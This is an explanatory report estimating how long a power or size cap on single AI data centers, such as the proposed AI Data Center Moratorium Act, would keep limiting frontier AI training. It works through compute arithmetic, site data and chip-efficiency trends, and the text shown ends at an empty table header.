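# How long a size or power cap on AI data centers keeps limiting frontier AI

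## What a facility cap limits

A facility cap is a legal or treaty limit on the electric power or floor area of a single data center. A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses the computers companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Governments could use a cap to slow or prevent the training of the most capable AI systems, called frontier models. Very large sites are hard to hide, so a limit on them looks enforceable. But the limit stays fixed while chips and training methods improve, so a site that obeys it can train a stronger model every year. A cap's lifetime is the time until such a site can train a model the cap was meant to prevent.

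### Training a frontier model

Most frontier models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Each consists mainly of a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word or word fragment. A procedure then compares the prediction with what came next and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers repeat this over a large share of the text on the internet, then train the model further on tasks whose results they can score.

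AI computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, such as 2.5 times 1.2. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide for the research institute Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) puts a recent frontier training run at around 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A single chip performing 10^15 FLOP per second would take about 3,200 years to complete that run. Splitting the work across 100,000 such chips would cut this to under twelve days if they never waited for data, but in practice they often do, so the run takes longer.

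Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the H100's peak speed at 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second in the low-precision number format that most frontier training runs use. A newer chip with a peak of 5 × 10^15 FLOP per second therefore counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

The hundred thousand chips share each step of the training and have to combine their results as they go, so slow connections leave expensive hardware idle. Companies therefore pack the chips closely into cabinets called server racks and put the racks together on one site. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and uses over 100 kilowatts (kW), about ten times as much as a common rack in a data center without AI. Frontier training compute grows around 5× per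 year, according to the same explainer. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has a planned computing speed more than 250 times that of the cluster that trained GPT-4, the company's leading model of 2023.

Training has needed large sites for these reasons, but this isn't a physical necessity. In late 2025 Epoch AI guessed that training within one site would remain the norm for two more years, but said this was far from clear. Companies can link distant sites by fiber-optic cable, and a cap on single sites would give them a strong reason to do so.

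### From megawatts to effective compute

A site's IT power is the power available to its computing equipment. Its facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses. A site with 800 megawatts (MW) of IT power and another 200 MW for cooling and losses has 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW), of facility power. Epoch usually assumes that facility power is 1.2 times IT power at the big cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere.

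A 1 GW cap on IT power permits 1,000 MW of computing equipment. The same cap on facility power permits about 830 MW at the lower ratio and 710 MW at the higher one. A 1 GW cap on average consumption would be looser than either. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity, so a site that averages 1 GW could have well over 1 GW installed.

How much computing a site can do depends on both its power and its hardware efficiency, the computing speed per watt. At 2 trillion FLOP per second per watt, 100 MW of chips deliver 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second. Chips twice as efficient deliver 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second from the same 100 MW.

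A model's capability depends on the methods and data used to train it as well as on the amount of training compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods and data reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a model that once took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train now takes 10^25, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a stated base year. After that tripling, a training run of 10^26 FLOP amounts to 3 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, because the old methods would have needed that much to get the same result.

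### Large sites, their visibility and their build times

The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. A fixed cap would directly stop this growth. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's xAI, follows with about 946 MW, and Stargate Abilene is third with about 824 MW. The five largest planned sites are considerably bigger.

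| Data center | IT power, November 2026 (MW) | Planned IT power (MW) | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | under 824 | 2,263 | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 1,925 | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | under 824 | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | under 824 | 1,632 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,531 | 2027 |

On these figures, only New Carlisle exceeds a gigawatt of IT power today. Colossus 2 exceeds a gigawatt of facility power at either of Epoch's usual ratios, and Abilene does at the higher one. So a "gigawatt ban" would cover one existing site or several, depending on whether it counts IT power or facility power. A cap limits how much computing power a site could give to a single training run, though the owner may divide the site among many jobs and customers instead.

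Negotiators like power caps because outsiders can see big sites. Densely packed AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment has to stand outside, around the building or on its roof. Satellite images also show rows of backup generators and the substation that connects the site to the grid. Epoch AI counts and measures the cooling fans, estimates the cooling capacity from them, and uses that to estimate IT power. It estimates that the result is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

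For a site of 1,000 MW, that means anything from about 710 to 1,400 MW. This is accurate enough to tell a gigawatt site from a 20 MW one, but much too imprecise to enforce an exact limit without permits, meters or inspectors. Epoch at first mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Some of Amazon's buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, and sites below 100 MW are harder to find. Epoch estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 78%, although it deliberately leaves out many smaller and older sites. Estimates of how long a cap will last usually assume that inspectors can establish a site's power. The cap may fail much sooner where they cannot.

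Large sites also take time to build, which gives inspectors some warning. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of facility power. No site had reached a gigawatt when Epoch published the range, so it is partly based on projections, and the one-year figure was xAI's own plan for Colossus 2. Epoch's notes on the data explain that it counts from the first visible land clearing or construction, or from the permits for it, so the range excludes earlier work on land and financing.

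Schedules also slip. In November 2025 Epoch expected Fairwater to be fully operational by September 2027, but a year later it expected completion in the second quarter of 2028. Smaller sites can be built much faster. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. The long warning therefore applies much less to the sites a gigawatt ban would allow than to those it would forbid.

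### Four things a rule can limit

A rule meant to restrain training can limit a site's floor area, its power, its installed computing speed, or the compute used in each training run. Each of these limits leaves different things free to grow, though people often discuss them as if they were interchangeable.

| What the rule limits | Typical unit | What can still raise effective compute |
|---|---|---|
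| Floor area | square meters | denser racks, more efficient chips, longer runs, better algorithms, more sites |
| Power | megawatts | more efficient chips, longer runs, better algorithms, more sites |
| Installed computing speed | H100-equivalents | longer runs, better algorithms, more sites |
| Compute per training run | FLOP | better algorithms |

An area cap is the loosest of the four. Replacing ordinary 10 kW racks with 100 kW AI racks puts ten times the power on the same floor, even if the chips don't improve. A power cap prevents that increase but still allows more efficient chips. If a site complies with a 500 MW cap while hardware efficiency doubles and algorithmic efficiency triples, a training run of the same length delivers six times the effective compute.

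Recent trends suggest how much growth in training compute a power cap would still allow. Ostrovsky reports that the power required to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year. If training compute grew fivefold a year over the same period, power accounts for a factor of 2 and everything else, including more efficient chips and longer runs, for a factor of about 2.5. Algorithmic gains are in addition to this growth in compute.

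A cap on computing speed or on the training run itself would be harder to verify than a cap on a data center's size or power. Satellite images show a building's roof area quite well and its power roughly, but they don't show which chips are inside. Epoch usually has to infer that from estimates of which company owns which chips. The size of a training run is even harder to establish from outside, because the evidence is in the developer's own records and machines.

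Some legislators and the drafters of some proposed treaties still want to limit AI systems by the amount of computation used to train them. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), an investor's column opposed to the idea, describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would pause every AI system trained with 10^25 operations or more. That threshold is a tenth of Ostrovsky's figure for a recent frontier training run.

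### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Sanders has also proposed a rule about sites, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in the U.S. Senate on March 25. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a House version on June 24. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders' office, the bill would "slow down the development of AI to give democracy a chance to catch up". Its findings cite warnings of catastrophe from AI, and its conditions also concern jobs, electricity bills and the environment.

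Under the bill, a site counts as an AI data center if its maximum rated capacity or peak load exceeds 20 MW and it can either deliver 20 kW or more to a single rack or cool hardware with liquid. Press accounts often describe the bill by its 20 MW threshold, which is only part of this definition. The 20 kW threshold is more than an ordinary rack draws and less than an AI rack draws. A site of any size also qualifies if its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define.

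Adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites under common control count as one, so a company could not avoid the cap by dividing a campus into parcels of 19 MW. It is unclear from the text whether a fiber link between sites in two distant cities makes them connected.

The U.S. Senate bill would forbid owners of new or existing sites that meet the definition to start or continue any "construction or upgrading". The ban would last until Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions and expressly end it. One condition is federal review of AI products before release. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas and conduct inspections to verify compliance. The bill would also prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for AI at scale, to countries without comparable laws.

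Strictly speaking, the bill is a freeze rather than a cap, because it doesn't require existing sites to shrink. If it had taken effect in November 2026, New Carlisle would have stayed near 1,037 MW of IT power instead of growing to 1,925 MW. The largest American site would then have remained at about a gigawatt, fifty times the bill's threshold.

How strict the freeze would be depends on the meaning of "upgrading", which the bill does not define either. Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) refers instead to the "expansion of existing data centers". If upgrading means only expansion, owners could replace installed chips with newer ones in the same building, and computing speed would keep rising at constant power. If it also covers new chips, the freeze comes close to a limit on installed computing speed. The second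 reading seems stronger because the bill's definition of a data center includes equipment "such as server racks". A court might still have to decide which changes count as repairs and which as upgrades.

Neither version is close to becoming law. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill, Daly (2026) wrote in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* that it was unlikely to advance and that most lawmakers of both parties had rejected a moratorium. At the end of August, LegiScan's page for the House version, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), showed no action in either chamber beyond referral to committee.

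The Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. On November 17, a group of House members and members-elect called for the bill's passage (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Rep. Frank Pallone, the likely next chair of the main House committee concerned, had already threatened a nationwide moratorium in July, according to Siegel's *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (2026).

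The current bill has little time left to pass. The next Congress begins on January 3, 2027 (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*), and bills that have not passed by then lapse. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, win 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and get the signature of a president whose administration has pushed for more data centers.

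## Choosing the test and converting megawatts into training compute

Whether a facility cap still works after some years depends on its aim. Supporters may want to stop companies from building the largest sites, keep AI below a certain level of capability, or slow its progress. A cap can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others, so estimating how long it will work starts with choosing which aim to test it against.

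### Three tests of a cap

A cap passes the construction test if companies build something different because of it. A cap of 1 GW of IT power passes, since the five largest planned sites would all have to shrink. A 3 GW cap fails for now, because Epoch AI projects no site above 2.3 GW up to May 2028. The test is easy to apply using plans and permits, but a pass is weak evidence that a cap limits AI. For example, a company could split a 2 GW campus into two distant sites and link them well enough to train one model, leaving its AI training mostly unchanged.

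The fixed-capability test is stricter. A cap passes it while no site that complies with the cap can train a model above a stated capability level, for example a model that can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. A cap's lifetime is how long it passes this test. Every fixed power cap eventually fails it unless chips and algorithms stop improving first.

Under the relative test, a cap works if developers are behind where they would have been without it. This test best fits Sanders's stated aim of slowing AI down to let democracy catch up. It is also the hardest to check, because nobody can observe the world without the cap.

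A cap can fail the fixed-capability test and still pass the relative one. Suppose, using made-up round numbers, that each year better chips double the computing speed per watt and algorithmic efficiency grows fivefold. A site with constant power then gains a factor of 10 in effective compute each year. If the largest site's power would double every year without the cap, its effective compute would grow by a factor of 20 instead. Both sites start with 1 unit of effective compute, and the capability that worries the legislators requires 100.

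| Years after the cap starts | Effective compute with the cap | Effective compute without it | Lead without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 2× |
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 4× |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8× |
| 4 | 10,000 | 160,000 | 16× |

The capped site reaches 100 after two years, when the cap fails the fixed-capability test. The cap still passes the relative test, because developers without a cap would have reached 100 about five and a half months earlier and would be at 400 by the two-year mark. Their lead keeps growing and reaches about eleven months by the end of year four.

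Readers can accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the cap worked. Eleven months may be worth a lot to a legislature that needs time to write rules, but it is worth much less to someone who thinks no one should ever train a model with that capability.

In the example, algorithms improve equally fast with and without the cap. If the cap also slows research, the capped site gains less than a factor of 10 a year, and the cap does better on both tests.

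### Stating a fixed capability

The fixed-capability test requires somebody to name the capability. A law could list dangerous tasks or set a benchmark score, but new models have outgrown one benchmark after another. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues for a more durable measure, log-perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word fragment in text it hasn't seen before. Assuming the usual natural logarithm, a score of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct fragment a probability of about 40%, and a score of 0.76 means about 47%.

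OpenAI scored its models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki links scores below 0.8 to transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that he wants laboratories to agree on a first limit, defined by a measure of this kind, and to cross it only after meeting a concrete safety condition. The same measure could define the capability level that a facility cap is meant to prevent. One could then estimate when a permitted site will be able to train a model that scores, for example, 0.70.

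However, the blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that log-perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out everything developers do to the model afterwards. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and models became far more useful in between. Anyone judging a cap by log-perplexity alone would have thought for most of that time that the cap was still limiting frontier AI.

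Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because the companies split text into fragments differently. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test data and method of splitting text, and reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Other companies generally don't have access to that test data.

Log-perplexity has lately been falling much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation group METR. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 would take four and a half years at the old rate and under eight months at the new one.

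Neither rate applies directly to a capped site, though. OpenAI used more and more hardware for training over this period, so its scores reflect both growth that a power cap would stop and growth that a cap would allow. The new trend also covers only a few models. Thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects its shape is an artifact of the measurement, but doubts that Ord is right.

However the level is defined, estimating the cap's lifetime requires estimating how much compute it takes to reach that level. If no model has reached it yet, that estimate is a forecast. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known in advance which capabilities would appear at which score.

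### The lifetime formula

Let C be the effective compute that a permitted site can put into one training run on the day the cap starts. The capability in question needs R times as much, and R is called the compute gap. If effective compute at constant power grows by a factor g each year, the site can supply C × g after one year, C × g² after two years and C × g^t after t years. The lifetime ends when the supply equals the need:

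C × g^t = R × C

C cancels, which leaves g^t = R. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = ln(R) / ln(g)

The yearly factor g is the gain in hardware efficiency times the gain in algorithmic efficiency. In the example above, g is 2 × 5 = 10 and R is 100, so the lifetime is ln(100) / ln(10) = 2 years.

If R is 1 or less, a permitted site can train the model on the first day, so the cap's lifetime is zero. If chips and algorithms have both stopped improving, g is 1 and the cap holds forever.

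Between these extremes, errors in R change the cap's duration only modestly. At g = 10, the cap lasts 3.6 months longer if the true gap is 200 instead of 100, and a tenfold error shifts the duration by one year.

Mistakes about g are worse because they scale the cap's whole lifetime. With a gap of 100, a cap lasts two years at g = 10 and 2.9 years at g = 5. If algorithms stopped improving and only chip efficiency kept doubling every year, it would last 6.6 years. Refining the growth rate first is therefore usually the best way to improve the estimate.

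The formula assumes that a site's computing speed grows smoothly and steadily. In practice it rises in steps, because chips arrive in generations and owners take time to install them. The formula also assumes that the developer trains on one site and that runs don't get longer. Training across several sites or running for longer would shorten the cap's lifetime.

### From megawatts to FLOP

Finding R for an actual cap requires knowing how much training compute a permitted site can supply. This is the product of the site's IT power, the number of chips per megawatt, each chip's peak speed, the utilization and the length of the run. Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic.

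The table below shows this calculation for a gigawatt site and for a site of 20 MW, the size at which Sanders's moratorium bill starts to apply.

| Step | 1 GW of IT power | 20 MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, at 1,160 H100-equivalents per MW | 1.16 million | 23,200 |
| Peak speed, at 10^15 FLOP per second each | 1.16 × 10^21 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| Useful speed, at 35% utilization | 4.1 × 10^20 | 8.1 × 10^18 |
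| Compute in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) | 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

The figure of 1,160 H100-equivalents per megawatt comes from Colossus 2, which Epoch AI credits with 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW of IT power in July 2026. The ratio differs a lot between sites, mostly because they use different chips.

| Site and date | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW | 100-day run on 1 GW of such hardware |
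|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Papillion, August 2024 | 237 | 80,000 | 340 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| Colossus 1, February 2025 | 278 | 200,000 | 720 | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, October 2025 | 321 | 370,000 | 1,150 | 3.5 × 10^27 |
| New Carlisle, March 2026 | 910 | 690,000 | 760 | 2.3 × 10^27 |
| Colossus 2, mid-2026 | 946 | 1,100,000 | 1,160 | 3.5 × 10^27 |

New Carlisle had nearly as much power as Colossus 2 but only about two thirds of the computing capacity. A cap in megawatts therefore lets companies with more efficient chips have more compute than others.

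A calculation from the power use of a single chip also supports the ratio. The processors, memory and network equipment around a chip draw power in addition to the chip's own rating. For servers not based on Nvidia chips, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rating by 1.74 to include that equipment. A chip rated at 1,000 watts then accounts for 1,740 watts of IT power, so a megawatt supports about 575 such chips. If each is as fast as two H100s, a megawatt supports about 1,150 H100-equivalents.

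The 35% utilization is somewhat optimistic. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a newsletter article for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% for most kinds of training. They assume much less for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and learns from its scores, because the chips spend much of that time generating answers. Their range is for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and slower connections between chips, so a modern site might do better. The 100 days are a round number, and a 200-day run would double the result.

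Grok 4's training run provides a rough check on these assumptions. According to Ostrovsky, xAI trained the model at Colossus 1, which had about 200,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 10^15 FLOP per second per H100-equivalent and 35% utilization, Colossus 1 would have needed 83 days. That is a plausible length for a training run, but it doesn't confirm the individual assumptions, because errors in two of them could cancel out.

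### What an H100-equivalent measures

Chips can work with numbers of different precision. An 8-bit number takes half the space of a 16-bit number, and an H100 can process about twice as many 8-bit numbers per second, but with larger rounding errors. The H100-equivalent is based on 8-bit speed. The definition in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some numbers.

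The worked case uses 10^15 FLOP per second, about half the H100's 8-bit speed and close to its 16-bit speed. Denain and Wu give a 16-bit speed of 9.89 × 10^14 for the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100. The calculation therefore counts chips by their 8-bit speed but assumes they run at their 16-bit speed. If the run used only 8-bit arithmetic, at the same 35% utilization, the gigawatt site would supply 6.9 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 3.5 × 10^27.

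Epoch believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, but the lower figure may still be reasonable because developers rarely get the full benefit of the faster arithmetic. Memory and connections don't speed up along with it. Treated as an 8-bit run, the worked case has a utilization of about 18%, which is within Denain and Wu's range of 15% to 35%. Applying that whole range to 8-bit speed gives 3.0 to 6.9 × 10^27 FLOP, so the true capacity of a gigawatt site could easily be twice the worked figure. At g = 10, that doubling would shorten the cap's lifetime by 3.6 months.

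Comparisons between older and newer chips are even less reliable. Some chips can't do 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI uses their 16-bit speed instead. A chip that matches the H100 in 16-bit work then counts as only half an H100-equivalent. Epoch warns in the notes to its database of AI supercomputers that the H100-equivalent isn't a well-defined measurement. The unit is good enough for estimating a cap's lifetime, where an error of a factor of two changes the result by a few months. A law that limited installed computing speed would have to specify the arithmetic precision, or owners and inspectors could get figures for the same building that differ by a factor of two.

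### If the cap counts facility power

Epoch AI tracks 96 sites that have 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power in total, a facility-to-IT ratio of 1.3. At that ratio, a site with 1 GW of facility power has about 770 MW for computing and can supply 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch uses ratios of 1.2 and 1.4 for different kinds of owner, which give 2.9 × 10^27 and 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

Whether a cap counts facility power or IT power hardly affects how long it lasts. Even if facility power is 1.4 times IT power, counting facility power makes the cap last less than two months longer at g = 10. But it would give owners a reason to cut their cooling losses, because each megawatt saved on cooling could go to chips.

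Under a 1 GW limit on average consumption over a year, a site with 2 GW of IT power could run at full power for 100 days, then drop to about 0.6 GW for the rest of the year, and still average 1 GW. Its 100-day training run would reach 7 × 10^27 FLOP, twice as much as a 1 GW limit on installed power would allow.

The moratorium bill avoids this problem because it counts peak power, which probably means facility power. If so, a 20 MW site would have 14 to 17 MW for its chips and could supply 5 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

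### Comparison with the largest training runs

By the worked figures, a gigawatt site can supply about seven times the compute of Grok 4, the largest run for which Epoch had an estimate in July 2026. The site could repeat that run in about two weeks. So a gigawatt cap that began today could prevent only capabilities that need more than about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, which excludes those of a model like Grok 4.

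The comparison with Grok 4 probably overstates the site's capacity relative to the largest run to date, because xAI released that model in July 2025 and developers rarely publish the compute behind their models. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, slightly more than the gigawatt site supplies. The true figure may be well below that, because the estimate extrapolates from a single, unusually large run. If the largest run to date used 10^27 FLOP, a permitted site could still supply three and a half times as much.

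Growth has also been uneven. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of the earlier GPT-4.5. But more developers now train at a scale that was recently rare. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and projects about thirty such models by the start of 2027.

A gigawatt cap would still start to limit the largest training runs soon. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. At 1,160 H100-equivalents per megawatt, that would take about 2,150 MW, more than twice what the cap allows at one site.

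Even a site with 20 MW of IT power could supply more than four times the training compute of Claude 3 Opus, a leading 2024 model from Anthropic, in 100 days. Epoch AI roughly estimates that model's training compute at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4's, based on its benchmark scores. The site would pass 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in Sanders's other bill, after about two weeks, and would take almost two years to match Grok 4. If the 20 MW also had to cover cooling, the site could still supply more than three times Claude 3 Opus's training compute in 100 days.

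Tightening a cap adds little time when growth is fast. Suppose a capability needs 3.5 × 10^29 FLOP with today's methods. The compute gap is then 100 for a gigawatt site and 5,000 for a 20 MW site. With the made-up growth factor of 10, the gigawatt cap lasts two years and the 20 MW cap lasts 3.7 years, so shrinking the permitted site to a fiftieth of its size adds 1.7 years.

### The share of compute that goes into a final run

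The worked case gives the entire site to a single run for 100 days, which developers don't normally do. Before the final run that produces the model they release, they run many smaller experiments, generate training data and train models they never publish.

Denain and Wu estimated what share of research compute spending goes into final runs. They took total spending from the pre-IPO filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They estimated how much compute went into each released model and priced it at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Final runs came to 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. An earlier Epoch estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion.

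These shares are uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the MiniMax total, and its cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. They are also shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

More recent figures are less detailed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of this went to final training runs.

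For a company with only one site, the share of the year spent on final training runs matters a great deal. A 100-day run on the whole site takes 27% of the year. If the company could spare only 10% for final runs, it would have about 36 days, enough for 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 3.5 × 10^27.

Large developers have many sites, however. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and used roughly half for research and training and the rest to serve users. A single gigawatt site with the chips of Colossus 2 could provide all of that research and training compute. Under a cap on single sites, such a company could run its experiments and serve its users from other permitted sites, keeping one site free for the final run. The full 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP is therefore an upper bound on what one site can put into a 100-day run under the worked assumptions, and a developer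 that badly wanted the largest possible model could come close to it.

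## More computing from the same power and the same building

Under a power cap, the hardware part of the yearly growth factor g is the growth in computing per watt, since the watts stay constant. Two measurements of the long-run trend give a factor of about 1.3 to 1.4 a year. The newest chips roughly fit that range, but only for low-precision arithmetic.

### Two measurements of the trend

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) compares chips by their peak speed per watt in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% a year, the best chips double their efficiency about every two years. In late 2024 the H100 delivered up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per second per watt, and Meta's in-house MTIA chip up to 2.1 × 10^12.

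A site also has to power ordinary processors, network switches and cooling, so chip efficiency alone may be a misleading measure of the site's gains. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, therefore measured whole systems. They fitted a trend to 57 AI supercomputers that started operating between January 2019 and March 2025 and were among the world's ten fastest at the time, dividing each system's peak 16-bit speed by the peak power of the whole facility. Efficiency grew 1.34-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.43, which includes Epoch's estimate of 1.40.

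They are less independent than they look, though. Owners had reported power figures for only 15% of the supercomputers in the dataset. For the others, Pilz and colleagues multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.03 to cover other computing equipment, then by a second factor for cooling and losses. Because the 2.03 is the same for every chip and year, the estimates for most systems mainly reflect the chips' ratings and miss any savings in processors or switches.

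Comparing only the first and last record holders gives slower growth. In March 2025 xAI's Colossus was over 50 times as fast as Summit, the leading system of 2019, and needed about 23 times as much power. Computing per watt had slightly more than doubled in six years, or grown roughly 15% a year. Two systems are much weaker evidence than 57, but they show how sensitive such estimates are to the choice of systems.

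Both trends use 16-bit speed throughout. Developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training in the late 2010s and have since been moving to 8-bit. Neither trend includes the gain from the move to 8-bit, and this omission matters a great deal for the newest chips.

### The chips of 2026

The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips, from 2022. Blackwell followed in late 2024 and Rubin in 2026. According to gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis found that 8-bit computing speed per watt rose by 47% from Hopper to Blackwell and by 83% from Blackwell to Rubin.

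The chips' published speeds and power ratings give the same result. *Vera Rubin*, a SemiAnalysis article (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), puts Rubin at about 3.5 times the speed of Blackwell's GB200 version in 8-bit work but only 1.6 times in 16-bit work. It lists Rubin's maximum power as 2,300 watts, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 watts for Blackwell. The table uses 1,200 watts for Blackwell and Nvidia's own speeds for Rubin.

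| Chip | Rated power (W) | 8-bit speed (FLOP per second) | 8-bit speed per watt | 16-bit speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | 700 | 2.0 × 10^15 | 2.8 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 1,200 | 5.0 × 10^15 | 4.2 × 10^12 | 2.1 × 10^12 |
| Rubin | 2,300 | 17.5 × 10^15 | 7.6 × 10^12 | 1.7 × 10^12 |

In 8-bit arithmetic, computing per watt grew 2.7-fold in about four years, or 28% a year. In 16-bit arithmetic, it grew by about a quarter over the same four years and fell between Blackwell and Rubin. If Epoch's 16-bit trend had continued from the H100, the best chip of 2026 would deliver about 5.4 × 10^12 FLOP per second per watt, three times what Rubin does. Developers who still train in 16-bit arithmetic would therefore gain little from the newest chips. Pilz and colleagues point out that developers usually don't report which precision they use, so it is hard to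 tell how many still train in 16-bit.

Rated power is an imperfect basis for a capped site, because operators can use software to lower the power a chip draws. Rubin's two default settings are 2,300 watts, for maximum speed, and 1,800 watts, for the best performance per watt. Chu and colleagues report that the faster setting raises a rack's power by 20% but its performance by much less. Several big cloud companies and AI laboratories already run their chips below maximum power, partly because they are short of electricity. Under a cap, owners could buy more chips, run each one more slowly and get more computing per megawatt than the table suggests.

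Nvidia advertises 7 × 10^20 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic for a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin chips, or about 3,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt. That seems optimistic, because the entire site would have only 2,500 watts per chip. Hashrate Index puts a rack of 72 Rubin chips at about 190 kW in the efficient setting and 230 kW in the fast one, so the racks alone would need about 2,640 watts per chip even in the efficient setting. Nvidia has probably combined the chips' full speed with a power budget too small to run them all at that speed at once.

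Peak speed per watt may also understate the gain. Nvidia projects that training one type of large model within a month would take a quarter as many Rubin chips as Blackwell chips. A 72-chip Blackwell rack draws about 120 kW, according to a hardware comparison by Sun, so a Rubin rack draws 1.6 to 1.9 times as much power. Nvidia's projection therefore implies 2.1 to 2.5 times as much training per watt, compared with 1.83 times based on peak speed.

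The difference is larger when a trained model generates text. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports 5.4 times the performance per megawatt on early Rubin samples running the language model DeepSeek R1. Reinforcement learning involves generating a lot of text, so developers who rely heavily on it could gain more from new chips than the arithmetic ratings imply.

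### Computing per megawatt at actual sites

Dividing Epoch's estimates of a site's computing capacity by its estimates of IT power gives another check.

| Site and date | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
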